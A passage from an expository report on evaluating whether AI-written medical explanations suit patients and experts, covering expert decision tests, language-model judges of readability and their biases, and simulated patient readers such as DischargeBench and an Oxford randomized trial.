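1. Does the explanation contain a concept that is new to you?
2. Does it connect that concept to something you may already know?

An explanation counted as "informative" if the reader answered yes to both questions. Readers who answered no to the first question got the next harder version, and those who answered no to the second got the next easier one. This procedure is useful for testing audience fit because it can show that an answer is too simple or too hard.

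The participants had an elementary education, a high school education, or a graduate degree in physics or psychology. Five people from each group judged each of 40 questions. For physics graduates, only 19% of questions had an informative explanation at their own level. Across all groups, GPT-4's explanations were informative about 20% less often, in relative terms, than those the researchers had picked. The researchers used only GPT-4 explanations that judges in the first experiment had placed at the intended level, so an explanation could look suitable for graduates without being useful to them.

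The 19% probably exaggerates the problem. Joshi and colleagues removed specialized questions, such as "Why is quantum entanglement paradoxical?", and kept those that ordinary people thought they could answer with some help. Physicists have the least to learn from answers to such questions. Each person also started with a version chosen at random, so a physicist who found the high school version informative stopped there and never saw the graduate one. Neither problem explains why the human choices did better, since the questions and procedure were the same for both.

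Grouping people by education also doesn't reliably separate those who know a topic from those who don't. A physics graduate, for example, may know no more than anyone else about why countries have flags. Because the two questions rely on self-report, a wrong explanation can also pass, since an invented cause is new to every reader and may connect well with what they already know.

The researchers used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 with a single prompt, no examples and no follow-up questions. Current models may do much better, so the 50% and 19% figures shouldn't be taken as estimates for them. The two questions are still worth using if testers check the replies. They can ask pharmacists to write down one thing they learned from an answer, then check whether it is true and whether similar pharmacists who haven't read the answer already know it.

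### Measuring what experts do

Experts usually read an answer to act on it, so a test should look at what they decide. The table shows how such a test could work for the pharmacist's version of the ibuprofen answer.

| Measure | Task | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decision | A man on warfarin with an INR in range wants ibuprofen for a sprained ankle | Advises against it and suggests paracetamol |
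| Use of the exception | A doctor has prescribed an oral NSAID to a warfarin patient because nothing else works, without stomach protection | Contacts the doctor about a proton pump inhibitor, dose, duration and monitoring |
| Time to find a fact | "Does a normal INR rule out the risk?" | Finds the right answer quickly |
| Noticing an omission | The same prescription, but the AI's answer doesn't mention stomach protection | Raises it anyway |
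| Well-judged confidence | "How sure are you of your decision, from 0 to 100%?" | More confident when right than when wrong |

Other specialists should agree on the acceptable decisions beforehand, and some pharmacists should decide the cases without the answer.

Tests need to measure accuracy and time together. *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) tested a language model that helps doctors choose treatments for liver cancer. With its help, the share of residents (doctors still in training) whose first choice was correct rose from 63.3% to 73.0%, while their average decision time fell only from 26.3 to 23.5 seconds. More senior doctors were about equally accurate with and without help, but their time fell from 59.2 to 27.4 seconds. Measuring only the accuracy of first choices would have missed the main benefit to the senior doctors. Measuring only time would be worse,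 because doctors can also decide faster by accepting every suggestion without thinking.

Reading time also measures how much unnecessary explanation slows readers down. At 240 words a minute, 60 extra words about what warfarin is take 15 seconds. A pharmacist who consults 40 such answers a day would lose ten minutes.

To find out whether a detail can be cut, a tester can randomly give half the pharmacists a version of the answer without it. Suppose the detail is a reminder about stomach protection, and 95% of those who read the full answer ask about stomach protection. If 93% of the others do too, pharmacists hardly need the reminder. If only 60% do, the reminder has to stay.

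Experts also need to notice when the AI is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 licensed physicians each made 16 paired decisions about skin conditions. They did not learn from the invitation that the model's answers and citations were wrong in some cases. Access to the model improved their overall accuracy but also led them to rely on wrong answers.

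An example with invented numbers shows how both can happen. Suppose pharmacists decide 75% of cases correctly by themselves, and an AI system is right in 86% of cases. With its help, they are right 95% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is then

0.86 × 95% + 0.14 × 40% ≈ 87%

Participants do 12 percentage points better with the AI than without it, but 35 points worse in the cases where it is wrong. A tester should therefore include some answers with planted errors, such as "An INR in range excludes this risk", report those cases separately, and tell participants about the errors afterward.

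Confidence matters because it affects whether an expert checks an answer. A common way to score it is

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. Suppose three pharmacists each get eight out of ten cases right. One is 99% sure every time and scores 0.196. Another is 80% sure every time and scores 0.160. The third is 95% sure when she is right and 50% sure when she is wrong, and scores 0.052. All three are equally accurate, but only the third knows which decisions to check.

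Professionals' opinions of an AI system can't replace these measures. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), 29 physicians and medical students tried a clinical assistant for five days and rated it highly. Its net promoter score, the percentage of enthusiasts minus the percentage of critics, was 81.2 among the 16 who completed the final evaluation. The researchers also calculated a "conservative" score of 44.8 for all 29, the same result as counting the 13 who didn't complete it as neutral. If all 13 had been critics, the score would have been zero. Nobody independently checked whether the assistant's answers were accurate.

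Specialists may also respond differently from other users to tailoring. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) used language models to adapt explanations of AI-generated plans to their users, with case studies in construction and agriculture. Non-experts and AI experts became more likely to accept explanations like the adapted ones, but experts in the field itself did not. The numbers were small; for instance, the number of non-experts who gave the level of detail the top rating rose from two to four. People may also accept an explanation and still make a bad decision with it, and a specialist may reject one because she has spotted a mistake.

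### Experts outside their specialty

A specialist in one field may be close to a layperson in another. *Understanding Primary Care Physicians’ Comprehension of Eye Care Notes* surveyed primary care physicians and endocrinologists, who treat many people with diabetes. These doctors had difficulty telling from eye doctors' notes whether a patient had diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, and were unsure how well they had understood the notes. They blamed abbreviations and terms specific to eye care. The abbreviations save eye doctors time, so a note can work well for them and still confuse other doctors.

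These physicians probably knew more about eyes than most physicians do. Of the group, 38% had done an ophthalmology rotation in medical school and 26% had done one during residency. Both figures are above national estimates, so the average physician may find the notes even harder to understand.

Suppose a dentist has just pulled a tooth and wants to prescribe ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin. She knows the drug and worries about bleeding, but she may think a normal INR makes the combination safe. The version written for patients is too basic for her, and the one written for pharmacists may leave out things she needs explained. She may need the pharmacists' version with an added clause on what the INR does and doesn't measure.

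A tester should recruit dentists as a separate group and report their results separately. If 95% of 80 pharmacists and 60% of 20 dentists decide a case correctly, the combined figure is a reassuring 88%, even though two in five dentists were wrong. The tester also has to ask about experience, as with patients, because job titles are not enough to define the groups. For example, a nurse who runs a warfarin clinic may know more about the INR than a dermatologist does.

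## Language models as judges of difficulty

Developers often ask a language model to grade an answer instead of testing it on readers. Unlike a readability formula, the model processes the whole answer, and its score can reflect whether the text explains its terms or puts its ideas in a sensible order. But the score is still a proxy for what readers understand, and a model can grade very consistently while measuring something else.

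### Setting up a judge

The instructions for a judge normally describe a reader, a scale and the form of the reply. For the patient's version of the ibuprofen answer, they might run:

> The reader is an adult who started warfarin last week and has no medical training. Rate how easily this person could understand the answer below, from 1 (needs a health professional to explain it) to 5 (clear on first reading). List any words or sentences that could confuse them, then give the score.

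If the prompt doesn't describe the reader, the model has to assume one, and a score for "the general population" is no use for an answer meant for pharmacists. Defining the points on the scale usually helps too. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, Grossman and Chen (2026) tested ten open models on 14 collections of text in six languages. Human raters had scored seven of the collections on a six-level scale of language proficiency. Adding the definitions of those levels to the prompt raised the correlation between the models' ratings and the human ratings by 0.125 on average, though it lowered it for two of the three English collections.

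Asking a model to give reasons for its difficulty score gives the writer something to fix. However, the model may have arrived at the score in some other way and then produced a plausible justification for it.

The same judge can also give the same text different scores. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites tests in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts with randomness turned off, but as few as 70% at a higher setting. Averaging several runs reduces this noise. Grossman and Chen instead averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If a model gives a 60% probability to a score of 4, 30% to 3 and 10% to 5, the text gets 3.8 instead of 4. This improved the results on all 14 collections, partly because fewer texts tied.

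Repeating a judgment does not remove bias. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash was highly consistent from run to run, yet it chose the answer in one position about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge.

### Sixty summaries and thirteen measures

Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared five model judges and eight readability formulas with readers' ratings. The ratings came from the experiments by August and colleagues, in which 593 people rated how easy summaries of scientific papers were to read, on a scale from 1 to 5. The comparison used 60 summaries of ten papers, with two summaries of each paper written by an expert and four by a language model. Cachola and colleagues averaged the ratings for each summary, which had about 20.

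| Formula | Correlation with readers | Model | Correlation with readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dale–Chall | 0.37 | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.56 |
| Coleman–Liau | 0.36 | Mixtral | 0.54 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 | Gemma 7B | 0.54 |
| Gunning Fog | 0.21 | Mistral 7B | 0.52 |
| Flesch–Kincaid | 0.16 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 |
| Spache | 0.13 | | |
| Automated Readability Index | 0.10 | | |
| Linsear Write | −0.06 | | |

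Every model did better than every formula, and one summary shows why. It described a breath test for "acute respiratory distress syndrome" and explained the term as a very serious lung disease. Readers rated the summary 4.05 on average, and all five models rated it 4 or 4.5. Flesch–Kincaid, which doesn't account for explanations, put it at grade 13.9.

The judges' scores also differed between very different kinds of writing. Llama 3.3 70B gave computer science abstracts an average score of 1.31 and research articles rewritten for children 4.40. Flesch–Kincaid, by contrast, ranked the abstracts second easiest of ten collections. Yet researchers still use readability formulas far more often. Grossman and Chen found 337 papers published in 2025 that used them and five that prompted a language model for a score.

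### What a correlation of 0.56 supports

A correlation of 0.56 means that the judge's scores account for about 31% of the variation in readers' ratings (0.56²). If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the judge will pick the easier of two summaries 69% of the time, compared with 62% for Dale–Chall and 50% for random guessing.

With 60 summaries, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's correlation runs from about 0.36 to 0.71, while the one for Dale–Chall runs from 0.13 to 0.57. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, especially when both measures scored the same texts. But Cachola and colleagues tested the difference directly and found that the judge's advantage over Dale–Chall was not significant (p = 0.14), though its advantage over Flesch–Kincaid was (p = 0.02). The intervals are probably too narrow and the p-values too low, because the 60 summaries cover only ten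 papers.

The researchers tried three prompts and reported the one with the best average across the five models. This did not inflate the top result, since Llama 3.3 70B did slightly better with the other two prompts (0.58 and 0.59). Its first place is less certain, because on another measure, which compares only the order of the scores, it came fourth and Mistral 7B came first.

The bigger limitation is that August and colleagues asked how easy the summaries were to read and did not test comprehension. In the study that tested PEMAT's materials on readers, average ratings correlated at 0.65 with comprehension. Suppose the same were true here. If a judge correlates at *a* with ratings, and ratings correlate at *b* with comprehension, the judge's correlation with comprehension can be anywhere in the range

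ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.56 and b = 0.65, the range is −0.27 to 0.99. The judge might be an excellent guide to comprehension or a slightly misleading one, and only a comprehension test can show which.

The average ratings also combine ratings from different audiences. Readers new to a topic rated the plainest expert-written summaries 1.49 points easier than the researchers' own wording, but knowledgeable readers did not. A judge that predicts the average may therefore be wrong about both groups.

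### Ranking versions of one answer

A developer usually wants to know which of two versions of an answer is clearer. A high correlation across many topics doesn't show that a judge can tell, as these invented results illustrate:

| Topic | Version | Readers' comprehension | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing hands | A | 90% | 4.4 |
| | B | 84% | 4.6 |
| Warfarin and ibuprofen | A | 70% | 3.4 |
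| | B | 62% | 3.6 |
| Gene therapy | A | 50% | 2.4 |
| | B | 42% | 2.6 |

The correlation over all six texts is 0.94 because the judge correctly scores hand washing as easier than gene therapy. But it scores the worse version of each answer as easier, so a developer who used its scores to choose between versions would make all three answers harder to understand.

Real judges also do worse on versions of the same text than on separate texts. With plain prompting, Grossman and Chen's main English model reached a correlation of 0.89 on a collection of separate texts at different levels, but only 0.49 on news articles that each came in three versions. It picked the simpler of two short sentences only 32% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from guessing because ties counted as errors. Using the probabilities instead of whole-number scores raised the correlation on the news articles to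 0.61 and the accuracy on the sentence pairs to 56%.

The sentence test was hard, since many pairs differed by only a word or two. But a developer refining an answer makes changes that small. The eye-tracking study by Gruteke Klein and colleagues found a similar weakness in stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Grossman and Chen combined each judge's score with the score from the best formula for the collection, giving the judge more weight when it reported more confidence. The combination averaged 0.74 across the 14 collections, compared with 0.60 for either the formula or a plainly prompted judge alone.

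Language-model judges may have less of an advantage over readability formulas on AI-written text. Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025), in *Readability Reconsidered*, used Llama 3.3 70B as a judge on five collections, including the "why" explanations collected by Joshi and colleagues. On the human-written explanations, its rank correlations with people's judgments of the level were 0.68 to 0.73, while the best formula reached 0.59. On GPT-4's explanations, its correlations were 0.43 to 0.53, and a syllable count reached 0.47. The length of GPT-4's explanations revealed much about their intended level.

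A finer scale did not necessarily produce finer distinctions. When Belem and colleagues asked for scores from 0 to 100 on a set of school science texts, 81% of the scores fell on just three values.

### Length, style and wording

Early model judges tended to favor longer answers, but some newer ones don't. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three models preferred answers padded with filler, Claude preferred the shorter answers, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between answer length and verdict in any of the 21 judges they tested, though they used only one set of instructions.

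Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They showed each judge pairs of answers, altered a detail that should not matter, and measured how much more often the verdict changed than when they repeated the same request. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the five 2026 models, compared with 37 and 21 for two older OpenAI models. But all five now switched away from the better answer too often when the researchers had padded it.

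A judge that marks down padding might also mark down a sentence explaining what warfarin does, which could matter for patients. Lukassen and colleagues did not test this, and they warn that their results may not apply to judging whether an explanation helps a lay reader.

The newer models also changed their verdicts when the researchers rewrote an answer in an emotional tone or added a fake citation to the better answer. Counting a fake citation against an answer may have been reasonable. The changes caused by tone are harder to justify, although the rewriting may also have made some answers less clear. A tester comparing a warm answer with a neutral one should check whether the warmth is affecting the judge's verdict.

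Judges may also favor the style that chatbots write in. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) applied Cachola's three prompts to every abstract from a major AI conference between 1987 and 2024. Six models gave the abstracts similar readability scores for decades, then much higher scores after 2022, when AI writing assistants became widely available. Readability formulas instead showed a long decline. The paper concludes that judges reward AI-assisted prose for sounding fluent. But the assistants may have made the abstracts clearer, and only tests on readers could settle this.

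A judge that prefers AI prose would bias any comparison between a chatbot's answer and a hospital's leaflet. Lukassen and colleagues also cite earlier research in which judges favored their own output, but did not test for this themselves. A tester can use a judge from a different developer than the model that wrote the answer, but this won't help if the judge favors AI prose in general. A better check is whether the judge rates AI answers more favorably than human ones that readers understood equally well.

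Small changes to the instructions can have large effects. In Cachola's study, Gemma's correlation with readers was 0.55 with a simple prompt and 0.33 with one that added guidelines for science writing. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two judges agreed moderately with experts on three qualities of news summaries, but their agreement on fluency was below chance. Under the instructions, a fluent summary had no formatting problems, and every summary was in lowercase. The judges may have penalized the missing capitals, which the experts apparently ignored.

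### What a novice does not know

A pharmacist can forget that patients don't know what an INR is, and a language model trained on medical text may make the same kind of mistake. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 models' predictions of how difficult exam questions were with real students' results. The average rank correlation was 0.28. It was 0.13 for questions from the US medical licensing exam, each of which more than 300 medical students had tried.

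More capable models were not reliably better at judging difficulty. GPT-5 did best on the medical questions, at 0.36, but averaged 0.34 over all four exams, below GPT-4.1's 0.44. The advanced models' predictions clustered toward the easy end, overestimating what students could do. The models' predictions also matched each other more closely than they matched the students' results, so a panel of several models can make the same errors.

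Predicting who will fail an exam question is a different task from judging an explanation, and some other evidence is more favorable to using language models as judges. In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 almost perfectly worked out what characters in a story believed, without attributing its own knowledge to them. But the story included what each character had seen. When a model judges an explanation for a new warfarin patient, the prompt doesn't include the fact that he takes "bleed" to mean cuts and nosebleeds, so the model has to know already that such misunderstandings are common.

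The gap between models and readers also affects surprisal, the measure that did best in the eye-tracking study. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reports that as models have become better at predicting the next word, their predictions have become worse at explaining how people read. A model trained on millions of medical papers can easily predict a phrase that a patient has never seen. *Glitter* (Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková, 2026), a paper on administrative documents, similarly points out that some texts are highly predictable for a model but incomprehensible to people.

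### Overall scores and narrower checks

Asking a model for separate scores on clarity, accuracy and style may not produce separate information. *DETECT* (2025) compared human and model ratings of simplified German texts. Scores for simplicity and for preserving the meaning correlated at 0.82 for the models and 0.25 for people. The human raters recognized that a text could be simple and wrong, while the models mostly repeated one overall impression in each score.

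A tester can instead ask the model for something a person can verify. The table shows three such checks on the patient's version of the ibuprofen answer.

| Request | Correct result | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| List the technical terms and quote the explanation of each | "Warfarin" has no explanation | Everyday words with a medical meaning, such as "bleed" |
| Quote the words that give each key message | The model finds all three messages | Whether a patient would notice or understand them |
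| Using only the text, say whether the patient can take Nurofen | The text does not say | The model may know that Nurofen is ibuprofen |

If the model flags "warfarin" as unexplained, the writer can confirm this in seconds and decide whether it matters. The writer can't do this with a score of 3 out of 5, because the score doesn't identify a specific problem.

The Nurofen question shows that a model can use its own knowledge to fill a gap in a text that a patient could not fill. A tester can detect this by deleting a key message and repeating the check, which is equivalent to giving comprehension questions to people who have not read the text. If the tester deletes the sentence recommending paracetamol and the model still reports that the text recommends it, the check is measuring what the model already knew.

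The model also needs material from the source. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge missed a faulty answer when given only the question and the answer, but flagged it when also given the source passages. For the ibuprofen answer, that means giving the model key messages taken from the medical source.

Some narrow measures require little judgment. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) measured complexity by the percentage of words missing from the Dale–Chall list, the number of separate facts, and length. GPT-4.1 identified the facts, and the researchers checked 25 examples by hand. Comparing the facts before and after simplification would show if a rewrite became easier by leaving out half the advice.

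The evidence that narrow checks predict comprehension better than overall scores is encouraging but thin. It includes the link between QAEval and comprehension in the trial by Guo and colleagues. A model can also find a message in the text much more easily than a worried patient can, so readers may miss a message that the model finds. An answer probably needs rewriting if even the model can't find the message.

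### Checking a judge against readers

To find out how far to trust a judge, a tester needs a calibration set of answers that both real readers and the judge have scored. Readers' scores are themselves noisy, which limits how high the correlation can go. If the scores of two individual readers correlate at r, and each answer's score is the average of k readers, the ceiling is about

√(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r))

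With r = 0.3, the ceiling is 0.75 for three readers per answer and 0.95 for 20. A judge that reaches 0.56 therefore does fairly well when compared with the average of three readers, but has plenty of room to improve when compared with the average of 20. Each average in Cachola's study comes from roughly 20 readers.

Readers can agree with one another and still measure the wrong thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated for qualities such as coherence and relevance. The same judge's ratings correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, but their ratings depended on the article being summarized and hardly at all on the system that wrote the summary.

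The reason is unknown, and the two groups followed different procedures, so this doesn't show that laypeople are poor raters. But it does mean that a judge's agreement with humans tells readers little unless they know who the humans were. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies, which used a median of three human experts, and 13 of them used none. Even good agreement with doctors would not show that a judge can predict what patients understand.

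The calibration set should include several versions of each answer so the tester can measure the correlation within topics. To do this, the tester subtracts each topic's average from both the readers' scores and the judge's, then correlates what is left. In the invented example about hand washing, warfarin and gene therapy, the correlation falls from 0.94 to −0.99.

Averaging scores over whole systems can hide just as much about a judge's accuracy on individual texts. *CourtPressGER* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.99 between a judge's scores and human rankings of AI-written press releases about court decisions. The correlation is between averages for ten model configurations, so it does not show that the judge can decide whether a particular press release is fit to publish.

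If the judge will approve or reject answers, the tester also needs to know its error rates at the chosen cutoff. Raw agreement with people overstates how well a judge performs, because some agreement happens by chance. Norman and colleagues found that 85% agreement on one widely used benchmark corresponded to a kappa, which corrects for chance, of only about 0.48. The table shows invented results for 200 answers, 50 of which readers had misunderstood too often.

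| Judge's score needed to pass | Bad answers passed (of 50) | Good answers rejected (of 150) | Share of passed answers that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 30 | 6 | 17% |
| 4 or more | 14 | 33 | 11% |
| 5 | 3 | 96 | 5% |

Without the judge, 25% of the answers would be bad. A cutoff of 4 lowers that to 11%, which might be enough for choosing drafts to test on patients, but not for sending advice about warfarin straight to them. Even with the strictest cutoff, the true share of bad answers that gets through could be as high as 16%, because the set contains only 50 bad answers. The tester should also choose the cutoff on one set of answers and measure the errors on another, since the cutoff that does best on any one set does so partly by luck.

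A language model judge needs to be tested separately for each audience. A quick check is to give it two versions of an answer about ibuprofen, one written for patients and one for pharmacists, and have it score both twice, first with the reader described as a patient and then as a pharmacist. If the patient version scores higher both times, the judge is probably measuring difficulty rather than audience fit. If the ranking changes with the reader, the tester still has to compare the scores with what real patients and pharmacists do.

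A judge that works well on one task may do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B, the best judge in Cachola's main comparison, ranked fifth of 21 on one of Norman's benchmarks and 20th on another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, but that agreement varied widely across tasks, instructions and models. A hospital therefore has to repeat the check when it changes the judge's model or prompt, and record which version it tested. Only 20% of the studies in the smaller review reported the model version.

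## Language models acting as readers

A language model acting as a simulated reader takes the comprehension test, rather than giving an opinion of the text as a model judge does. The tester describes a person to the model, has it read an answer or talk to a chatbot in that role, and then asks it the questions a real reader would get. The main attraction is speed, since a tester can question hundreds of simulated patients in an afternoon, including kinds of people who are hard to recruit.

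For the patient's version of the ibuprofen answer, the instructions might run:

> You are a 58-year-old bus driver who left school at 16. You started warfarin last week and know little about medicines. Read the answer below, then reply to each question as this person would. If he would not know, say so.

The tester could then ask the simulated bus driver what signs of bleeding would make him call a doctor. The ibuprofen answer doesn't describe any, so a real patient may not know. The model may well mention black stools, a sign of bleeding in the stomach, because it learned about them from medical texts. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the answer conveys this warning.

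### DischargeBench

In *DischargeBench*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) used simulated patients to test how well chatbots explain what to do after a hospital stay. They built 320 patients from anonymized hospital records, 20 for each of 16 groups of illnesses. Each patient had one of three levels of education, high or low health literacy, and accurate, partial or poor recall of their medical history. Each also had one of five personalities: neutral, conscientious, anxious, distrustful, or inclined to play down symptoms.

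A test has four steps:

1. The chatbot receives the doctor's discharge note and a profile of the patient, and explains the note in a conversation.
2. Llama 3.3 70B plays the patient, while another model checks each of the patient's turns and corrects it if it slips out of character.
3. The researchers remove the medical details from the patient's instructions and ask six open questions, such as which medicines to take and which symptoms should prompt a return to the hospital.
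4. A model judge compares each reply with the note and gives it 1, 0.5 or 0 points.

The third step is meant to ensure that the patient can learn the details of the case only from the conversation. A separate checklist measures how many of the required topics the chatbot covered.

| Chatbot | Topics covered | Simulated comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.66 | 0.67 |
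| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Even with the best chatbot, the simulated patients scored well below full marks. The eight chatbots rank in nearly the same order in both columns, with a rank correlation of 0.95, so a tester who only wanted a ranking could have used the checklist and skipped the questions to the patients.

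The patients' personalities affected comprehension more than they affected topic coverage. With GPT-5.5 as the chatbot, neutral patients scored 0.80 on comprehension and distrustful patients scored 0.53, while topic coverage ranged only from 0.64 to 0.73 across the five personalities. Every chatbot got its lowest comprehension score with distrustful patients and its second lowest with anxious ones.

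This drop is hard to interpret. Most of it came from distrustful simulated patients failing to restate their diagnosis. They are instructed to challenge the clinician and refuse questions that feel intrusive, and they keep this personality during the test. A real patient can understand a diagnosis and still reject it, so some of the low scores may reflect acted distrust rather than poor teaching.

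With distrustful patients, 16% of GPT-5.5's conversations never reached a proper end, mostly because the model playing the patient fell out of character. These failures can't explain the whole drop, because if all of those conversations had scored zero and the rest had scored 0.80, the average would still have been 0.67.

Jang and colleagues report comprehension by personality but not by health literacy or education, the traits that matter most for audience fit. Comparing scores across literacy levels would show whether describing a patient as having low literacy changes the score at all. The chatbots also had the advantage of a profile listing each patient's education, literacy and personality, which they would often lack in practice.

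To check the grading, three physicians scored the replies from 25 conversations. Agreement between the judge and the physicians was 0.62, compared with 0.82 between physicians, on a version of kappa that penalizes small disagreements less. The judge is usable but noticeably worse than a second physician. The check covers only whether a reply matches the note, and even perfect grading would not show what patients understand, because the replies did not come from patients. Jang and colleagues have not yet compared their scores with real patients' understanding, and they present the benchmark as a screening step before human testing.

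### Forgetting as an act

When the simulated patient answers the six questions, the whole conversation is still in its input, so it can consult every word. Its instructions limit it to what came up in the conversation, but nothing removes any of that information.

A language model playing a patient can therefore only pretend to forget. The "poor recall" setting in DischargeBench doesn't address this, because it describes how well patients remember their past illnesses, not what the chatbot has just told them. Real patients forget, as the Delft study of teach-back found when researchers phoned them a few days later. A tester could imitate this by deleting parts of the conversation before asking the questions, but would need data from real patients to know which parts to delete.

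*DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, shows why simulated scores also need a baseline. In it, 18 language models explained 49 discharge notes to patients played by GPT-4o-mini, who then took a multiple-choice exam. The patients scored 85% after talking to the best model and still scored 53% after talking to the weakest, whose delivery a model judge rated 1.5 out of 5. They also scored 53% with that model's written summaries, which the judge rated 1.6 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

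Each exam question had a correct answer, a distractor and an irrelevant option. Someone who learned nothing but could rule out the irrelevant option would score about 50%, so a score of 53% may mean almost no understanding. A tester can measure the actual baseline by giving the exam to the same simulated patients without the conversation or summary, just as testers give comprehension questions to people who haven't read the text.

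### Matching readers' answers

*Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated readers with real ones. On Prolific, 96 people read part of a discharge summary and answered ten questions with the text in view. The researchers used four summaries, chosen to be short or long and easy or hard. They then asked GPT-4 to answer as someone with or without a college degree.

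GPT-4 answered eight questions about the information in each of four summaries. Its answers matched those of people with more education in 28 of 32 cases (88%) and those of people with less education in 23 (72%). Random guessing would have matched about 28% of the time. The difference of five matches could easily be chance, though it fits the worry that models are worst at imitating the readers who most need help.

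The results were also unstable. When the prompt described the reader's gender instead of education, the match was 97% for men and 44% for women. This gap seems too large to reflect a real difference in how well GPT-4 can simulate men and women. Ma and colleagues conclude that even simple facts about a patient can improve or worsen a simulation.

A high match rate doesn't necessarily mean GPT-4 predicted comprehension. Several of the information questions asked whether readers knew something, such as "Do you know your diagnosis?", with the options "Yes", "I don't know" and "Not provided". These questions measure perceived understanding, so GPT-4 could match a reader who wrongly answered "Yes". On three such questions with high match rates, some people chose "I don't know", but GPT-4 never did.

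GPT-4's answers also varied too little. When asked how difficult a summary was, it usually chose one or two neighboring options, while people used all five. Some of this is expected, because the single description "someone without a college degree" covers many different people. A tester could describe each simulated reader in more detail, but would then have to show that the details shift the answers in the right direction.

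GPT-4 especially underestimated the difficulty of long texts. It rated both long summaries only "extremely easy" or "somewhat easy", while 30% of people rated the one with difficult language "somewhat difficult" or "extremely difficult". This is a serious fault for testing chatbots, which often write at length, because a model doesn't get tired or skip a paragraph as a person might. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may estimate difficulty better.

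### The Oxford trial

The strongest evidence comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized trial led by Oxford researchers and published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios, such as a sudden, severe headache on a night out. Each person had to choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind the choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

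The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. They collected 600 responses for each group and also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Names a relevant condition | Chooses the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
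| Simulated people using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People with a chatbot were no better at choosing an action than people without one, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% may exaggerate how much worse people did than the models alone. A response counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list, so naming more conditions gave a better chance of being correct. People named 1.33 conditions on average, and the models alone may have named more. The scoring can't explain why people did worse with a chatbot than without one, since the same rule applied to everyone.

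The conversations failed in two ways. First, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because people had not told them enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person added symptoms later. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two people described similar symptoms of a brain bleed to GPT-4o, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

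The second loss came after the chatbot gave its advice. Even when a relevant condition came up, people often left it out of their final response. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions people then listed, 39% were correct, so they did barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The second loss is more relevant to audience fit because the correct information was on the screen and the reader did not use it. But the trial can't distinguish misunderstanding from distrust or inattention. Participants were also paid £2.25 to act out a scenario, and people with real symptoms might read more carefully or be too frightened to.

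### Simulated users in the same trial

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They told the model it was a patient without medical knowledge, gave it the scenario, and had it consult each of the three chatbots ten times per scenario, for 300 conversations in all.

The simulated participants did much better than the real ones, as the table shows. They were also far too uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated participants chose the right action or none did. Real participants varied much more, even with the same scenario and chatbot.

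A simulation that overestimates people's scores could still be useful if its scores were lowest on the scenarios people found hardest. On scenarios where simulated participants scored 10 points higher at choosing an action, real participants scored only 2 to 3 points higher. Simulated and real scores were unrelated for naming conditions.

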